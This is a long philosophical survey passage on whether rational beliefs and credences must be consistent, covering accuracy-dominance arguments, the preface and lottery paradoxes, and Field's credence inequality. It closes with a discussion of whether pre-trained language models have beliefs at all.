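The last condition, strict propriety, matters a great deal. If we added up the differences without squaring them, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would score 1, and so would 0.5 and 0.5, so neither pair would dominate the other. Defenders of the theorem reject this measure because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who is 60% confident of rain would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting that credence but only 0.40 for claiming certainty. A critic could answer that strict propriety favours probabilistically coherent credences from the start. Joyce concedes that the conditions he imposed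 in 1998 were stronger than he needed and not all well justified.

Joyce's argument also assumes that we compare only credences in the same propositions. The argument seems to solve what Littlejohn, in *Who Cares What You Accurately Believe?*, calls the problem of "pretty patterns": if beliefs are supposed to fit the facts, why should it matter whether they fit one another? It seems to do so without giving the pattern any value of its own. But a person with no opinions has no differences to add up, and so has a perfect Brier score of 0. Pettigrew, who also defends the accuracy approach, avoids such results by comparing only credences in a fixed set of propositions. Littlejohn sees no clear reason why someone who simply wanted to promote accuracy should accept that limit.

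Dethier's own objection is that Joyce, in measuring accuracy, has to exclude possible worlds that break the laws of classical logic. If *p* and not-*p* could both be true, as Priest thinks they sometimes can, there would be a world where the perfect credence in each was 1. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would score 0.32 there, while 0.5 and 0.5 would still score 0.50, so the second pair would no longer dominate.

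The natural reason to ignore worlds where logical truths are false is that they are impossible, so accuracy in them does not matter. But many philosophers think it is also impossible for water to be anything other than H₂O. If we exclude every impossible world, some alternative will dominate any credence below 1 in "water is H₂O", and people who lived before modern chemistry would have been irrational not to be certain of it. To avoid this, we need to treat logical truths differently from truths that people can discover only by observation. Both kinds of truth are equally necessary, but they differ in the evidence people need. Dethier concludes that a concern for accuracy cannot support Joyce's conclusion without help from norms about evidence.

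### Avoiding one option and favouring the others

Even if the theorem's assumptions are sound, it is unclear what people should do about incoherent credences. In *Consistency, Obligations, and Accuracy-Dominance Vindications*, Daoust (2020) distinguishes two conclusions one might draw from arguments like Joyce's. The weak conclusion is that people ought not to be inconsistent, while the strong one is that they ought to be consistent, in the sense that something counts in favour of each consistent option.

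Daoust distinguishes a reason against having incoherent credences from a reason for having coherent ones. Similarly, a conclusive reason not to drink gin gives you no reason to drink petrol. Credences of 0.9 in *p* and 0.1 in not-*p* are probabilistically coherent, but if *p* is false, they have a Brier score of 1.62, about three times as bad as that of the incoherent pair 0.6 and 0.6. Daoust thinks that dominance supports only a reason against incoherence, so Joyce's argument and Kolodny's objection can both be sound.

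One reply is to treat all the consistent options as a single option, "being consistent". The only alternative is then being inconsistent, and if there is a conclusive reason against that, it favours being consistent. Daoust answers that this hides the differences Kolodny pointed to, since some consistent options consist entirely of false beliefs. Another reply is that people should move to whichever option dominates their current one. But that recommends only some of the consistent options, and Daoust takes Broome and others to want a justification that covers them all, including those of a person about whom we can say only that "at least he is consistent".

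The weak conclusion may be enough for many defenders of a consistency requirement, since a wide-scope ban on inconsistent beliefs isn't meant to recommend every set of beliefs it allows.

### Dominance and the evidence

A dominating option can also fit the evidence badly. Suppose you know that 60 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, and *p* is the proposition that the next ball drawn at random will be red. If your credences in *p* and not-*p* are both 0.6, the obvious correction is to lower the second to 0.4. But the corrected pair does not dominate the original, because it is more accurate if the ball is red (scoring 0.32 against 0.52) but less accurate if it is not (0.72 against 0.52). Every coherent pair that does dominate has a credence in *p* between about 0.49 and 0.51, which your evidence does not support.

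Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson have raised a conflict of this kind between avoiding dominance and matching one's credences to known chances. According to Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Joyce and Pettigrew reply that we can either weaken the rule against dominated options or judge credences by the accuracy we should expect given the objective chances. The second reply works well for the urn. Given a 60% chance of red, the expected scores are 0.48 for credences of 0.6 and 0.4, 0.50 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.52 for the incoherent pair, so the credences that fit the evidence score best. But this result depends entirely on the known chances, and probabilistic coherence is a by-product of following them, much as Kolodny would expect.

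### Credences that change the facts

Carr has a more basic doubt about whether Joyce's rule describes the pursuit of accuracy at all. Suppose your yoga teacher, who is always right, tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you will do it. If your credence in success is 1, you will succeed, and if it is 0, you will fail, so either credence will be perfectly accurate. A credence of 0.5 cannot be perfectly accurate whatever happens. Someone trying to be accurate would therefore choose 1 or 0. But credences of 0.5 in success and 0.5 in failure are probabilistically coherent, and by Joyce's theorem nothing dominates them.

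The two verdicts differ because ordinary decision theory compares what would happen if you took each option, while Joyce's rule leaves out the effects of having a credence. It compares credences of 1 and 0.5 in a world where you fall over, even though you would not have fallen over with a credence of 1.

Michael Caie has used cases where a credence makes itself inaccurate to argue that rational people should sometimes be incoherent. In Carr's version, you will succeed if and only if your credence in success is 0.5 or lower. The most accurate credences are 0.5 in success and 0 in failure. You would then succeed, and your Brier score would be 0.25, where lower is more accurate. No coherent pair of credences can score below 0.50.

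Caie concludes that people in such situations should violate the axioms of probability. Carr instead concludes that being rational is not a matter of pursuing accuracy. In the first handstand case, the teacher's information is perfectly balanced between success and failure, so a credence of 0.5 seems reasonable. It would be odd if the evidence supported certainty that you will succeed and certainty that you will fail, but nothing in between. Carr thinks that rational beliefs should match the world without trying to change it. Joyce's rule therefore gives the right verdicts, but its defenders need a justification other than the claim that belief aims at truth.

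Joyce answers by separating the choice of a state of mind from the state itself. It can be sensible to take a pill that will make you act irrationally later, but what you do later is still irrational. Similarly, it might be worth adopting incoherent credences even though they are defective once you have them. *Accuracy and Coherence* makes the related point that scores are tools for other people to evaluate someone's credences, not penalties that believers try to minimise.

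This also answers Phillips's mad scientist example, since accepting the offer could be worthwhile without making it rational to believe the contradiction. But it changes how consistency depends on truth. Incoherent credences are defective by the standard of truth whether or not becoming coherent would bring anyone closer to the truth, so consistency is no longer a means to true belief in the ordinary sense.

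### Getting closer to probabilistic coherence

Few people could make all their credences probabilistically coherent, for much the same reasons that they cannot check 138 beliefs for consistency. Joyce's theorem gives them no reason to prefer being slightly incoherent to being wildly incoherent, because other credences dominate theirs in both cases. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel try to provide such a reason. They measure how incoherent a set of credences is by its distance from the nearest coherent set, and they prove that every step straight towards that set makes the credences more accurate in every possible world. For example, lowering credences in *p* and not-*p* from 0.6 each to 0.55 each improves the Brier score from 0.52 to 0.505, whether or not *p* is true.

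Moving towards coherence can also bring a practical benefit. Suppose people who are 60% confident of winning a bet that returns £1 will pay 60 pence for it. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in both *p* and not-*p* will pay £1.20 for a pair of bets that is certain to return £1, and so lose 20 pence. With a credence of 0.55 in each, they will pay £1.10 and lose only 10 pence. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, credits Staffel with showing that some step towards coherence always brings both benefits.

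The guarantee covers only certain steps, though, so a less incoherent person is not always more accurate. Credences of 0.9 in *p* and 0.11 in not-*p* are nearly coherent, but if *p* is false, they score about 1.60, far worse than the 0.52 for credences of 0.6 in both.

Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021), objects that comparing people by how incoherent they are can make their rationality depend on luck. In his example, two people, A and B, have opinions about how strongly a coin favours tails. Each spreads their confidence over all the possible biases, and the total should be 1. B's total is about 3.14 and A's is infinite, so B is less incoherent. They then toss the coin once and update by multiplying their confidence in each bias by the probability of the result given that bias.

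| | A's total | B's total | Who is less incoherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | Infinite | 3.14 | B |
| After tails | Infinite | 1.57 | B |
| After heads | 1 | 1.57 | A |

If the coin lands heads, A becomes perfectly coherent and overtakes B. Both updated in the same way, so Babic thinks our view of who is more rational should not depend on the toss.

Statisticians often start from distributions with an infinite total when they want to assume very little, so the example's method of updating is more doubtful than its infinite total. Babic omits the usual last step, rescaling the result so that the total is 1, because it would erase the incoherence that De Bona and Staffel want to measure. But without this step, even a coherent person who started with equal confidence in every bias would have a total of 0.5 after one toss. The example may therefore show that incoherent people need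 a better way of learning from evidence, a question that Babic also thinks deserves more work. It does not affect De Bona and Staffel's proof, which is about credences at a single moment.

### From credences back to beliefs

Richard Pettigrew (2017), in *Epistemic utility and the normativity of logic*, uses the same method to find out which logical norms for all-or-nothing belief follow from the value of truth. A correct belief earns *R* points, a mistaken one loses *W* points, and suspending judgement scores 0. Anyone who believes both *p* and not-*p* is right once and wrong once, and so scores *R* − *W*. If *W* is greater than *R*, this is less than 0, so suspending judgement on both would score better whether or not *p* is true.

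The argument works only if *W* is larger than *R*. Daoust quotes Kevin Dorst's defence of this assumption. Someone who cared more about having true beliefs than about avoiding false ones would do well to believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails, which is clearly unreasonable. But Daoust notes that a concern for accuracy may not be enough to settle how to weigh these two aims. If so, the ban on contradictory beliefs depends partly on a preference for caution.

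With this assumption, Pettigrew can explain why people should respect what follows from a single belief. Suppose someone believes that Labour will win an election but disbelieves that Labour or the Greens will win. If the Greens win, both attitudes are mistaken, and otherwise exactly one is. Their total value is therefore always below 0, the value of suspending judgement on both, so suspending judgement would be better.

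It is also a mistake to believe that Labour will win while suspending judgement on whether either Labour or the Greens will win. The reverse attitudes, believing that one of the two parties will win and suspending judgement on Labour, would never score worse and would score better if the Greens won. This supports a limited form of closure that applies only to propositions the person is considering, so it does not require anyone to believe every trivial consequence of their beliefs.

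The results change when a conclusion depends on several beliefs together. Two of Ali's three beliefs about Superman can be right and one wrong, for a total of 2*R* − *W*. Suspending judgement on all three is certain to be better only if a mistake is more than twice as bad as a correct belief is good. For a book of 300 claims with a preface admitting an error, a mistake would have to be more than 300 times as bad, and someone that afraid of error would believe very little. Pettigrew concludes that, without such extreme weights, a concern for truth does not always require consistency and sometimes favours inconsistent beliefs.

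No choice of weights gives a general rule against believing *p* and believing *q* while suspending judgement on "*p* and *q*". MacFarlane called someone who does this logically obtuse, but the conjunction can be much less probable than either of its parts, so suspending judgement on it can have the highest expected accuracy.

Shoaibi argues that the method also fails for small sets of beliefs. Yaya believes that her key is in one of two desk drawers, because a trusted friend told her so. She has looked in the first drawer and believes the key is not there, but she also believes it is not in the second. If mistakes are bad enough, suspending judgement on all three propositions scores better in every case, as long as her other beliefs stay the same. But they cannot reasonably stay the same. If she no longer accepts what her friend said, she may have to stop believing that her friend is reliable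 or that the key is in the house. Those beliefs may be true, and losing them could lower her score by more than suspending judgement on the three propositions raises it.

So Yaya may not be able to rationally adopt the set of beliefs that dominates hers. Shoaibi compares her to someone who needs to strip a wire and has no wire stripper. Knowing that a wire stripper would work better than teeth doesn't help this person.

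One could reply that Yaya's beliefs are still worse than a possible alternative, which is enough for an evaluation in Steinberger's sense. Shoaibi accepts that logic may supply standards of this kind, but thinks logic also guides people as they make up their minds. Yaya can see that she should not keep all three beliefs, and a friend could help her by pointing out what follows from the first two. If the value of truth cannot explain that guidance, one option Shoaibi leaves open is to return to Kolodny's view that Yaya has misjudged her evidence.

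## The view that rational beliefs can be inconsistent

Nobody would advise Yaya to keep all three of her beliefs about the key. Three propositions that cannot all be true cannot all be very probable, so her evidence for at least one of them must be fairly weak. But a person can have excellent evidence for each of hundreds of beliefs that cannot all be true, and some philosophers think that she may then rationally keep them all.

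### The author and her preface

Some authors say in a preface that their book still contains errors. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, points out that they often sincerely believe this, and that the belief is sensible for an author whose readers have found mistakes in earlier books. The same author also believes every statement in the new book and can see that these beliefs are inconsistent, yet still seems rational.

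Makinson gives no probabilities, but numbers make the case clearer. Suppose a book makes 500 claims, and each has a probability of 0.99 on the author's evidence. Suppose also that the claims are independent, which means that the truth of some does not affect the probability of the others. The probability that the whole book is correct is then

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007,

and the probability that it contains an error is about 0.993. If it is rational to believe anything with a probability above 0.98, the author may believe all 500 claims and also the statement in the preface. That makes 501 beliefs that cannot all be true.

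"This book contains an error" is more probable than any single claim in the book. If a probability of 0.99 is high enough for her to believe each claim, it is hard to see why 0.993 is too low for her to believe the preface. It is therefore hard to defend the reply that she should believe only that an error is very probable.

The assumption of independence matters. If all the claims relied on the same document, they might all be true or all be false together, and the whole book could be as probable as each claim in it. But few books are like that, and the example requires only that the probability of a flawless book be below 0.02.

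Makinson's own tentative solution was to distinguish a rational belief from a rational set of beliefs. Each of the author's beliefs is rational, but the set is not, so she has to change something if she wants a rational set. Makinson called this implication "perhaps unwelcome", and it is hard to see what she should change, since every belief she could give up is well supported. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and proposes criteria for when people may reasonably keep them.

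### Kyburg's lottery

Henry Kyburg described a similar problem in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing, so it seems rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket. It is also rational to believe that one of them will win. Kyburg used the example to show that three attractive principles conflict:

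- It is rational to believe what is very probable.
- It is not rational to believe something you recognise as a contradiction.
- If it is rational to believe each of two propositions, it is rational to believe both of them together as a single proposition, their conjunction.

By the third principle, someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose may combine these beliefs into the belief that no ticket will win. This contradicts the belief that one ticket will win. Kyburg gave up the third principle, so on his view a person may believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they will all lose. Igor Douven's collection on the paradox, *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, presents the same conflict with the Lockean thesis in place of the first principle.

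In the lottery, each belief that turns out to be true makes the others less likely to be true, and once 999 tickets have lost, the last is certain to win. By contrast, if the author checks 499 of her claims and finds them all correct, the last still has a 0.99 probability of being true.

The evidence also differs. A ticket holder has only the odds, which are the same for the winning ticket as for the others, while the author has documents and witnesses for each claim. She can therefore know most of what her book contains, whereas most philosophers think that nobody knows before the draw that a particular ticket will lose. This difference matters to those who accept inconsistency in only one of the cases.

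### How many beliefs it takes

The Lockean thesis does not allow every kind of inconsistency. If *n* propositions are inconsistent, at least one is false in every possible world, so at most *n* − 1 are true. The average number of true ones, weighting each world by its probability, therefore cannot be more than *n* − 1. This average equals the sum of the propositions' probabilities, so

Pr(*p*₁) + Pr(*p*₂) + … + Pr(*p*ₙ) ≤ *n* − 1.

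Suppose a person believes only propositions with a probability above 0.98. Any 50 of these propositions must be consistent, because their probabilities add up to more than 49, whereas the probabilities of 50 inconsistent propositions can add up to at most 49. But 51 of them can be inconsistent. Imagine a raffle with 50 tickets and 51 equally probable outcomes: one win for each ticket, and one outcome in which nobody wins. "Somebody will win" is inconsistent with the 50 propositions that say of each ticket "this ticket will lose". Each of the 51 propositions is false in exactly one outcome, so each has a probability of 50/51, or about 0.9804.

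A threshold of 0.98 therefore rules out inconsistent sets of up to 50 beliefs, but no larger ones. Raising it to 0.999 moves the limit to 1,000 beliefs. Only requiring certainty would rule out inconsistent sets of every size, and that would leave people with very few beliefs.

The limit explains why Ravi's inconsistency seems so much worse than the author's. Ravi's two beliefs about taxes cannot both be more than 50% probable, so people who reject a general requirement of consistency can still agree with Kolodny that at least one of the beliefs lacks support.

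### Sets of beliefs that no other set beats

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson replace consistency with a different requirement. They borrow the idea of dominance from Joyce's theorem about credences and say that people should avoid any set of beliefs that another set beats in every possible world. *Dr. Truthlove* (Easwaran 2015) develops the idea for an imaginary scholar who loves believing truths, hates believing falsehoods, and gives no independent weight to evidence or consistency.

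The scoring is much like Pettigrew's. Suppose a true belief earns 1 point, a false belief loses 1.5 points, and not believing a proposition scores 0. As before, believing neither *p* nor not-*p* beats believing both, which always scores −0.5.

A lottery has three tickets, exactly one of which will win. Someone believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one will win. Whichever ticket wins, three of these four beliefs are true and one is false, for a total of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The table compares this set with some consistent ones.

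| Beliefs | Score if ticket 1 wins | Score if ticket 2 wins | Score if ticket 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket will win; 1 will lose; 2 will lose; 3 will lose | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One ticket will win | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One ticket will win; 1 will lose; 2 will lose | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| One ticket will win; 1 will win; 2 will lose; 3 will lose | 4 | −1 | −1 |

Some of the consistent sets do better if a particular ticket wins, but none does better in every case. To prove that no set could, give the tickets equal chances and work out the average score of each possible belief:

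- "Ticket 1 will lose" is true in two cases out of three and averages (2/3 × 1) − (1/3 × 1.5) = 1/6. The same goes for the other two tickets.
- "Ticket 1 will win" averages (1/3 × 1) − (2/3 × 1.5) = −2/3, and again the other tickets are the same.
- "One ticket will win" is always true and averages 1.
- A contradiction is always false and averages −1.5.

Every proposition about who wins is equivalent to one of these. The highest possible average comes from holding exactly the beliefs with positive averages. Those are the four inconsistent beliefs, and their averages add up to 1 + 3 × 1/6 = 1.5. A set that beat them in every case would have a higher average, so no such set exists.

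If a true belief earns *R* points and a false one loses *W*, a belief has a positive expected score when its probability is above *W*/(*R* + *W*). Here the threshold is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. For the author's threshold to be 0.98, a false belief would have to lose 49 times as many points as a true one earns. Easwaran shows that if people give every possibility some probability, and believe everything above such a threshold and nothing below it, no other set of beliefs beats theirs. A Lockean author therefore meets the new requirement even though her beliefs are inconsistent.

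Easwaran compares this explanation with Kolodny's. Both derive a rule about combinations of beliefs from a norm that applies to each belief separately, but Easwaran's norm is about truth and Kolodny's is about evidence. Neither explanation gives any value in itself to having beliefs that fit together.

The replacement has some odd consequences. It implies that the person in the table's second row is wrong to be so cautious, even though that person's one belief is consistent and certain to be true. If the penalty for a mistake were more than 2 points, the inconsistent set would be the one to avoid instead. Easwaran, following William James, accepts that the right amount of commitment depends on how much a person values truth and fears error. But many people who refuse to believe that a particular ticket will lose do not seem to be making any mistake, however much they value truth.

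The person in the last row picked ticket 1 as the winner for no reason. The requirement permits this person's beliefs too, because no other set of beliefs scores as well if ticket 1 wins. Easwaran presents the requirement as a minimum and allows that rationality may require more.

### What modesty requires

In *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), David Christensen uses the preface paradox to argue that rational beliefs need not satisfy consistency or closure. If they had to satisfy closure, an author who believed every claim in her book would also have to believe that the book contained no errors. If every earlier book in her field had contained some, she would have to believe that she had written the first flawless one. And if there were a prize for such a book, she would have to expect to win it.

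She could give up closure and stay consistent by taking no view on whether the book contains an error. But the record of earlier books is very good evidence that it does, and she would be ignoring that evidence only to avoid inconsistency.

The problem also arises outside books. Makinson notes that a philosopher who expects some of his present philosophical views to be wrong is just being honest, and that it would be overconfident of him to think them all correct. Most sensible people believe that at least one of their other beliefs is false. Anyone who believes this must be wrong about something, because either this belief is false or one of the others is.

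In *The Normative Role of Logic* (Field and Milne, 2009), Hartry Field finds examples from physics more interesting. Classical electrodynamics leads to absurd results when combined with other assumptions that physicists accepted. A physicist might know this, have no idea which claim to give up, and reasonably think that each one is probably right. But the limit on probabilities applies here too. If the absurdity follows from only ten claims, at least one of them has a probability of 0.9 or less, so the physicist can't be nearly certain of them all.

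Christensen still thinks that logic constrains rational credences, which must be probabilistically coherent. The author satisfies that requirement if she has a credence of 0.99 in each claim and 0.007 in the whole book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the normative status of logic, he regards all-or-nothing belief as too crude for serious theorising. A defender of consistency can reply that turning to credences avoids the original question, which was about belief.

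### A hundred letters

In *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, Littlejohn (2024) defends inconsistent beliefs without relying on the Lockean thesis. He starts from the role of belief in emotion. You can hope or fear that something has happened without believing it, but you cannot be pleased or upset that it has happened unless you believe it has.

High probability does not seem to be enough for belief of this kind. Suppose your aunt writes that she saw your uncle Vic attack a prison guard. If she is reliable, you can reasonably believe her and be angry with Vic. Suppose instead you know only that Vic was one of many prisoners in the yard, and that all but one of them attacked the guard. With enough prisoners, Vic's guilt is more probable than it was given the letter. Yet most philosophers who discuss such cases think it would be unreasonable to blame him because of the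 odds alone.

Littlejohn explains the difference using a view he shares with Julien Dutant, that a belief is rational if it is likely enough to be knowledge. The letter could give you knowledge of what Vic did, but the odds could not. By the same test, nobody should believe that a particular lottery ticket will lose, but the author may believe each claim in her book. Unlike Kyburg, Littlejohn accepts inconsistency only in cases like the preface.

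In his main argument, you receive 100 letters, each from a reliable relative and each reporting a different death. You believe them all and grieve for everyone they mention. You are 95% confident in each letter, so you expect about five of them to be mistaken. Anyone who wants to avoid scepticism must allow you to keep these beliefs, because most large collections of ordinary beliefs can be expected to contain some errors.

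A reliable source now tells you that exactly one of the letters is wrong. If you believe this and keep your other beliefs, you are knowingly inconsistent. But you expected five mistakes and now expect only one, so your confidence in each letter should rise from 95% to 99%. A defender of consistency has to say that you could rationally hold all 100 beliefs before learning this but not after. Littlejohn finds this implausible, because if the beliefs were rational when you expected five mistakes, they should still be rational when you expect one.

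The argument is strong against anyone who explains consistency by the need to follow evidence or avoid falsehood, because the new information helps you do both. It is less effective against those who defend a direct requirement. Worsnip or Broome could say that before the news you had no outright belief that any letter was wrong, so your beliefs did not conflict. But they would then have to tell you to give up at least one belief about a death, though you have no evidence about which one is false, and Worsnip at least does not want to criticise people in this position.

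### Convicting everyone

Martin Smith defends consistency with a different theory of evidence. On his view, evidence supports a belief if it would take a special explanation for the belief to be false despite that evidence. If your aunt's letter is wrong, there must be some explanation, such as that she lied or mistook someone else for Vic. If a lottery ticket wins, no special explanation is needed, since some ticket had to win. Smith therefore agrees with Littlejohn about the lottery, but his theory implies that rational beliefs must be consistent.

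Smith supports this with an example about looting. During a riot, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop, and the till shows that only one of them paid. The police arrest Joe, who is one of the 100. If a court may convict Joe because there is a 99% chance that he is guilty, it may convict the others on the same evidence. But Smith thinks that convicting all 100 would amount to deliberately convicting an innocent person, even though nobody knows who that person is. By analogy, believing every claim in a set that you know contains a falsehood would be like deliberately believing a falsehood.

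Littlejohn replies that it matters whether you know *which* belief is false. He borrows an example from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a technician trapped in a transmitter room will die painfully unless someone interrupts the broadcast of a World Cup final. Scanlon thinks we should compare the technician's complaint with that of each viewer who would miss fifteen minutes of football, without adding the viewers' complaints together. Littlejohn suggests treating beliefs in the same way. For each letter, the case for believing it is that you would almost certainly gain knowledge, and the case against is a small risk of error. The case for belief is stronger in every comparison, and he argues that although the risks add up to a certainty of some error, this is not a further complaint against any particular belief.

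This comparison will not persuade someone who thinks that rationality applies to combinations of beliefs in their own right, since it assumes that we should assess beliefs one at a time. But the looting case does not help Smith much either. When courts convict thousands of people on good evidence, we can be practically certain that some of them are innocent, yet few people conclude that courts should stop convicting anyone. Convicting Joe seems wrong because the evidence against him consists only of odds, which is also Littlejohn's explanation.

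### Other ways to keep consistency

Kiesewetter holds that inconsistent people always go against their evidence, so he has to deny that the evidence supports all the beliefs about the lottery. In his view, the odds justify believing that a ticket will very probably lose, but not that it will lose. This fits how people behave, since they do not usually throw their tickets away before the draw.

It is harder to answer the preface in this way, because the evidence for the author's claims does not consist of odds. Kiesewetter could say that the record of earlier books is merely statistical and so does not justify believing that this one contains an error. Littlejohn has a version of the case that avoids this reply. Over a year, friends write interesting facts in your visitors' book, and the last one writes that an earlier entry is mistaken. All of your evidence is now testimony. Littlejohn considers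 the ways of avoiding inconsistency and objects to each:

- Rejecting only the last entry would be dogmatic.
- Rejecting one of the earlier entries would be arbitrary.
- Saying that it was never rational to believe the false entry would make rationality depend on facts you have no access to.
- Rejecting all the entries would be far too sceptical.

MacFarlane keeps a strict requirement and accepts that the author cannot meet all her obligations. She ought not to believe her claims while disbelieving that they are all true, but she also ought to admit that she has probably made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares her to a tragic heroine and adds that philosophers should accept such a conflict only as a last resort. The comparison seems to exaggerate her difficulty. People in tragic situations have something to regret whatever they choose, but an author who stands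 by her claims and admits she is fallible has done what her readers would want.

Hannes Leitgeb has tried to preserve consistency, closure and a link with high probability together. On his stability theory, published in 2013, everything a person believes follows from the strongest proposition she believes. That proposition must have a stably high probability. In the simplest version, this means its probability must stay above one half whatever she might learn that is compatible with it. Suppose a detective gives the butler an 80% chance of being guilty, and the cook and the gardener 10% each. No information compatible with the butler's guilt could reduce its probability to one half, so the detective may believe that the butler did it.

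"Ticket 1 will lose" fails this test despite its probability of 0.999. If you learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, the probability that ticket 1 would lose would drop to one half. You should therefore have no belief about whether it will lose. But whether the claim fails the test depends on which possibilities you distinguish. If you ask only whether ticket 1 will win, and not which ticket will win, there are two possibilities, and you may believe that it will lose.

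The theory can leave the author in the preface case with almost no beliefs about her book. If she distinguishes every possible combination of true and false claims, each combination has a tiny probability. With 500 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, the only thing she may believe about the book, apart from what is certain, is that its claims are not all false. Leitgeb has suggested that publishing a book commits an author only to the view that the great majority of its claims are true. That position is consistent, but most authors would say that they believed a particular claim if a reader asked about it. The theory can allow this if the reader's question changes which possibilities the author distinguishes. Her beliefs would then be consistent at any one time only because they changed with the question.

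Littlejohn discusses another theory on which beliefs depend on questions. Some philosophers think that believing something is just having it as your best guess. If Venus Williams has a 40% chance of winning a tournament and nobody else has more than 10%, you may believe that she will win when the question is who will win. When the question is whether she or someone else will win, you should believe that someone else will. These answers conflict, but you never give both to the same question. Littlejohn objects that a best guess is too weak to support the emotions that belief supports. After the tournament, a fan who knew only these odds might guess that Williams had won, but would not yet be pleased that she had.

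### What happens to deductive argument

If it can be rational to believe the premises of a valid argument and reject its conclusion, deductive arguments no longer seem to give us reason to accept their conclusions. Suppose a reviewer shows that three claims in a history book contradict one another. The author might answer that she never expected her beliefs to be consistent and sees no reason to change them.

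This answer fails because three inconsistent claims cannot all have a probability above two-thirds, so they cannot all reach her threshold of 0.98. The reviewer has shown that at least one of them is much less well supported than she thought. If the reviewer had pointed out only that her 500 claims and her preface were inconsistent, she would have learned nothing new about any of them.

Field gives this idea a general form. If premises *A*₁ to *A*ₙ together obviously imply a conclusion *B*, a person's credences (written *cr*) should satisfy

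*cr*(*B*) ≥ *cr*(*A*₁) + *cr*(*A*₂) + … + *cr*(*A*ₙ) − (*n* − 1).

If a person's doubt about a proposition is 1 minus her credence in it, the inequality means that her doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument should be no greater than the sum of her doubts about its premises. This is because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false.

With three premises at 0.99 each, the doubts add up to 0.03, and the credence in the conclusion must be at least

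(3 × 0.99) − 2 = 0.97.

With 500 premises at 0.99 each, the doubts add up to 5, and the lower limit is

(500 × 0.99) − 499 = −4.

No credence is below 0, so in this case any credence satisfies the inequality. The author can be very confident of each claim and have a credence of only 0.007 that they are all true. But if she had a credence of 0.9999 in each claim, her credence that they are all true would have to be at least 0.95, and she could no longer say in the preface that the book probably contained an error.

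The inequality therefore allows short arguments to support their conclusions, as well as long ones whose premises are nearly certain. It also explains why people are right to distrust a long argument from slightly doubtful premises. Makinson makes a related point by calling the rule of combining beliefs into a conjunction "lossy".

Field considered a simpler principle, that a person's credence in *B* should be at least as high as her credence in the conjunction of the premises. He rejected it because it sets no lower limit on her credence in the conjunction. It would allow someone with a credence of 0.95 in each of two premises to have a credence of 0.1 in their conjunction, whereas Field's inequality requires at least 0.9.

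The earlier limit on inconsistent beliefs also follows from the inequality. If the premises are inconsistent, they imply a contradiction, in which most people should have a credence of 0. Putting 0 on the left means that the credences in the premises must add up to at most *n* − 1. Field points out that the inequality does not depend on classical logic. In a logic like Priest's, where a contradiction does not imply everything, a person's credences in *p* and not-*p* may add up to more than 1.

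Field limits the principle to obvious implications because people cannot find all the others. Before Giuseppe Peano proved otherwise in 1890, any rational mathematician would have believed that a continuous curve could not pass through every point of a square. This belief was inconsistent with other things they accepted, but nobody could have been expected to notice. Field says that what counts as obvious depends on who is being judged and who is judging.

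The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the objection that probability theory may be enough on its own here, with logic as "little more than a redundant tag-along". But the inequality applies only when the premises imply the conclusion, and logic determines when they do. A more serious limitation is that the inequality constrains credences but doesn't determine when to believe anything outright. Without a threshold, or some other account of belief, it doesn't imply that Ravi should give up one of his beliefs about taxes.

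## Whether training gives a language model the aim of truth

Ravi and the preface author have beliefs, and the dispute so far has been about how those beliefs should fit together. A chatbot that tells one person that a bridge is safe and another that it isn't may have no beliefs about the bridge. If it has none, it may be no more irrational than a library that holds books that contradict each other.

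Hofweber and colleagues think that whether a language model is more like Ravi or more like the library depends on its training. They grant, for the sake of argument, that some of a model's internal states represent the world, but they deny that this is enough for belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow has no beliefs about those animals.

### Why a pre-trained model may have no beliefs

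Their argument starts with a model that has been through pre-training and nothing else:

1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that being false is enough to make it defective.
2. The standard of correctness for a model's internal states comes from the model's job.
3. A merely pre-trained model has one job, which is to give each possible next piece of text the probability that the training text supports.
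4. So its internal states are correct if they help it match the text, whether or not they are true.
5. So none of them are beliefs, and the model is arational.

If a language model has no beliefs, it cannot break a requirement that beliefs be consistent, whether that requirement holds in its own right or only because consistency helps us follow the evidence or believe what is true.

The fourth step may seem to overlook that a true picture of the world helps to predict text. A model that represents where cities are will be better at completing sentences about journeys. Hofweber and colleagues accept this but say that truth is then only a means to prediction. If a false but simpler picture predicted the text better, the model would do its job better with that picture. For example, if nearly everyone who writes about bulls says, falsely, that red enrages them, representing this as a fact will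 help a model predict what people write.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) supports the third premise with an experiment on very small models. The models were trained on problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. When all the wrong answers followed one false rule, a model with 3.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 47% of pairs, no better than guessing. When the wrong answers followed ten different rules, the figure was 90%.

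The right answers' share of the total probability fell from 48% to 39%, however, so that result does not show a growing preference for truth. They still won most of the pairs because the wrong answers split the remaining probability, which usually left each with less than the right answer. The right answers' share did not exactly match the training text, though. It was 59% in a model with 86 million parameters trained on text with random errors. Pre-training may therefore favour truth slightly when errors have no pattern, but not when they follow a consistent rule.

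Hofweber and colleagues also argue that requiring a pre-trained model to be consistent would mean requiring it to predict text badly, because the internet text it learns from contains contradictions. People learn instead from the world, which contains no contradictions even when the evidence about it is mixed.

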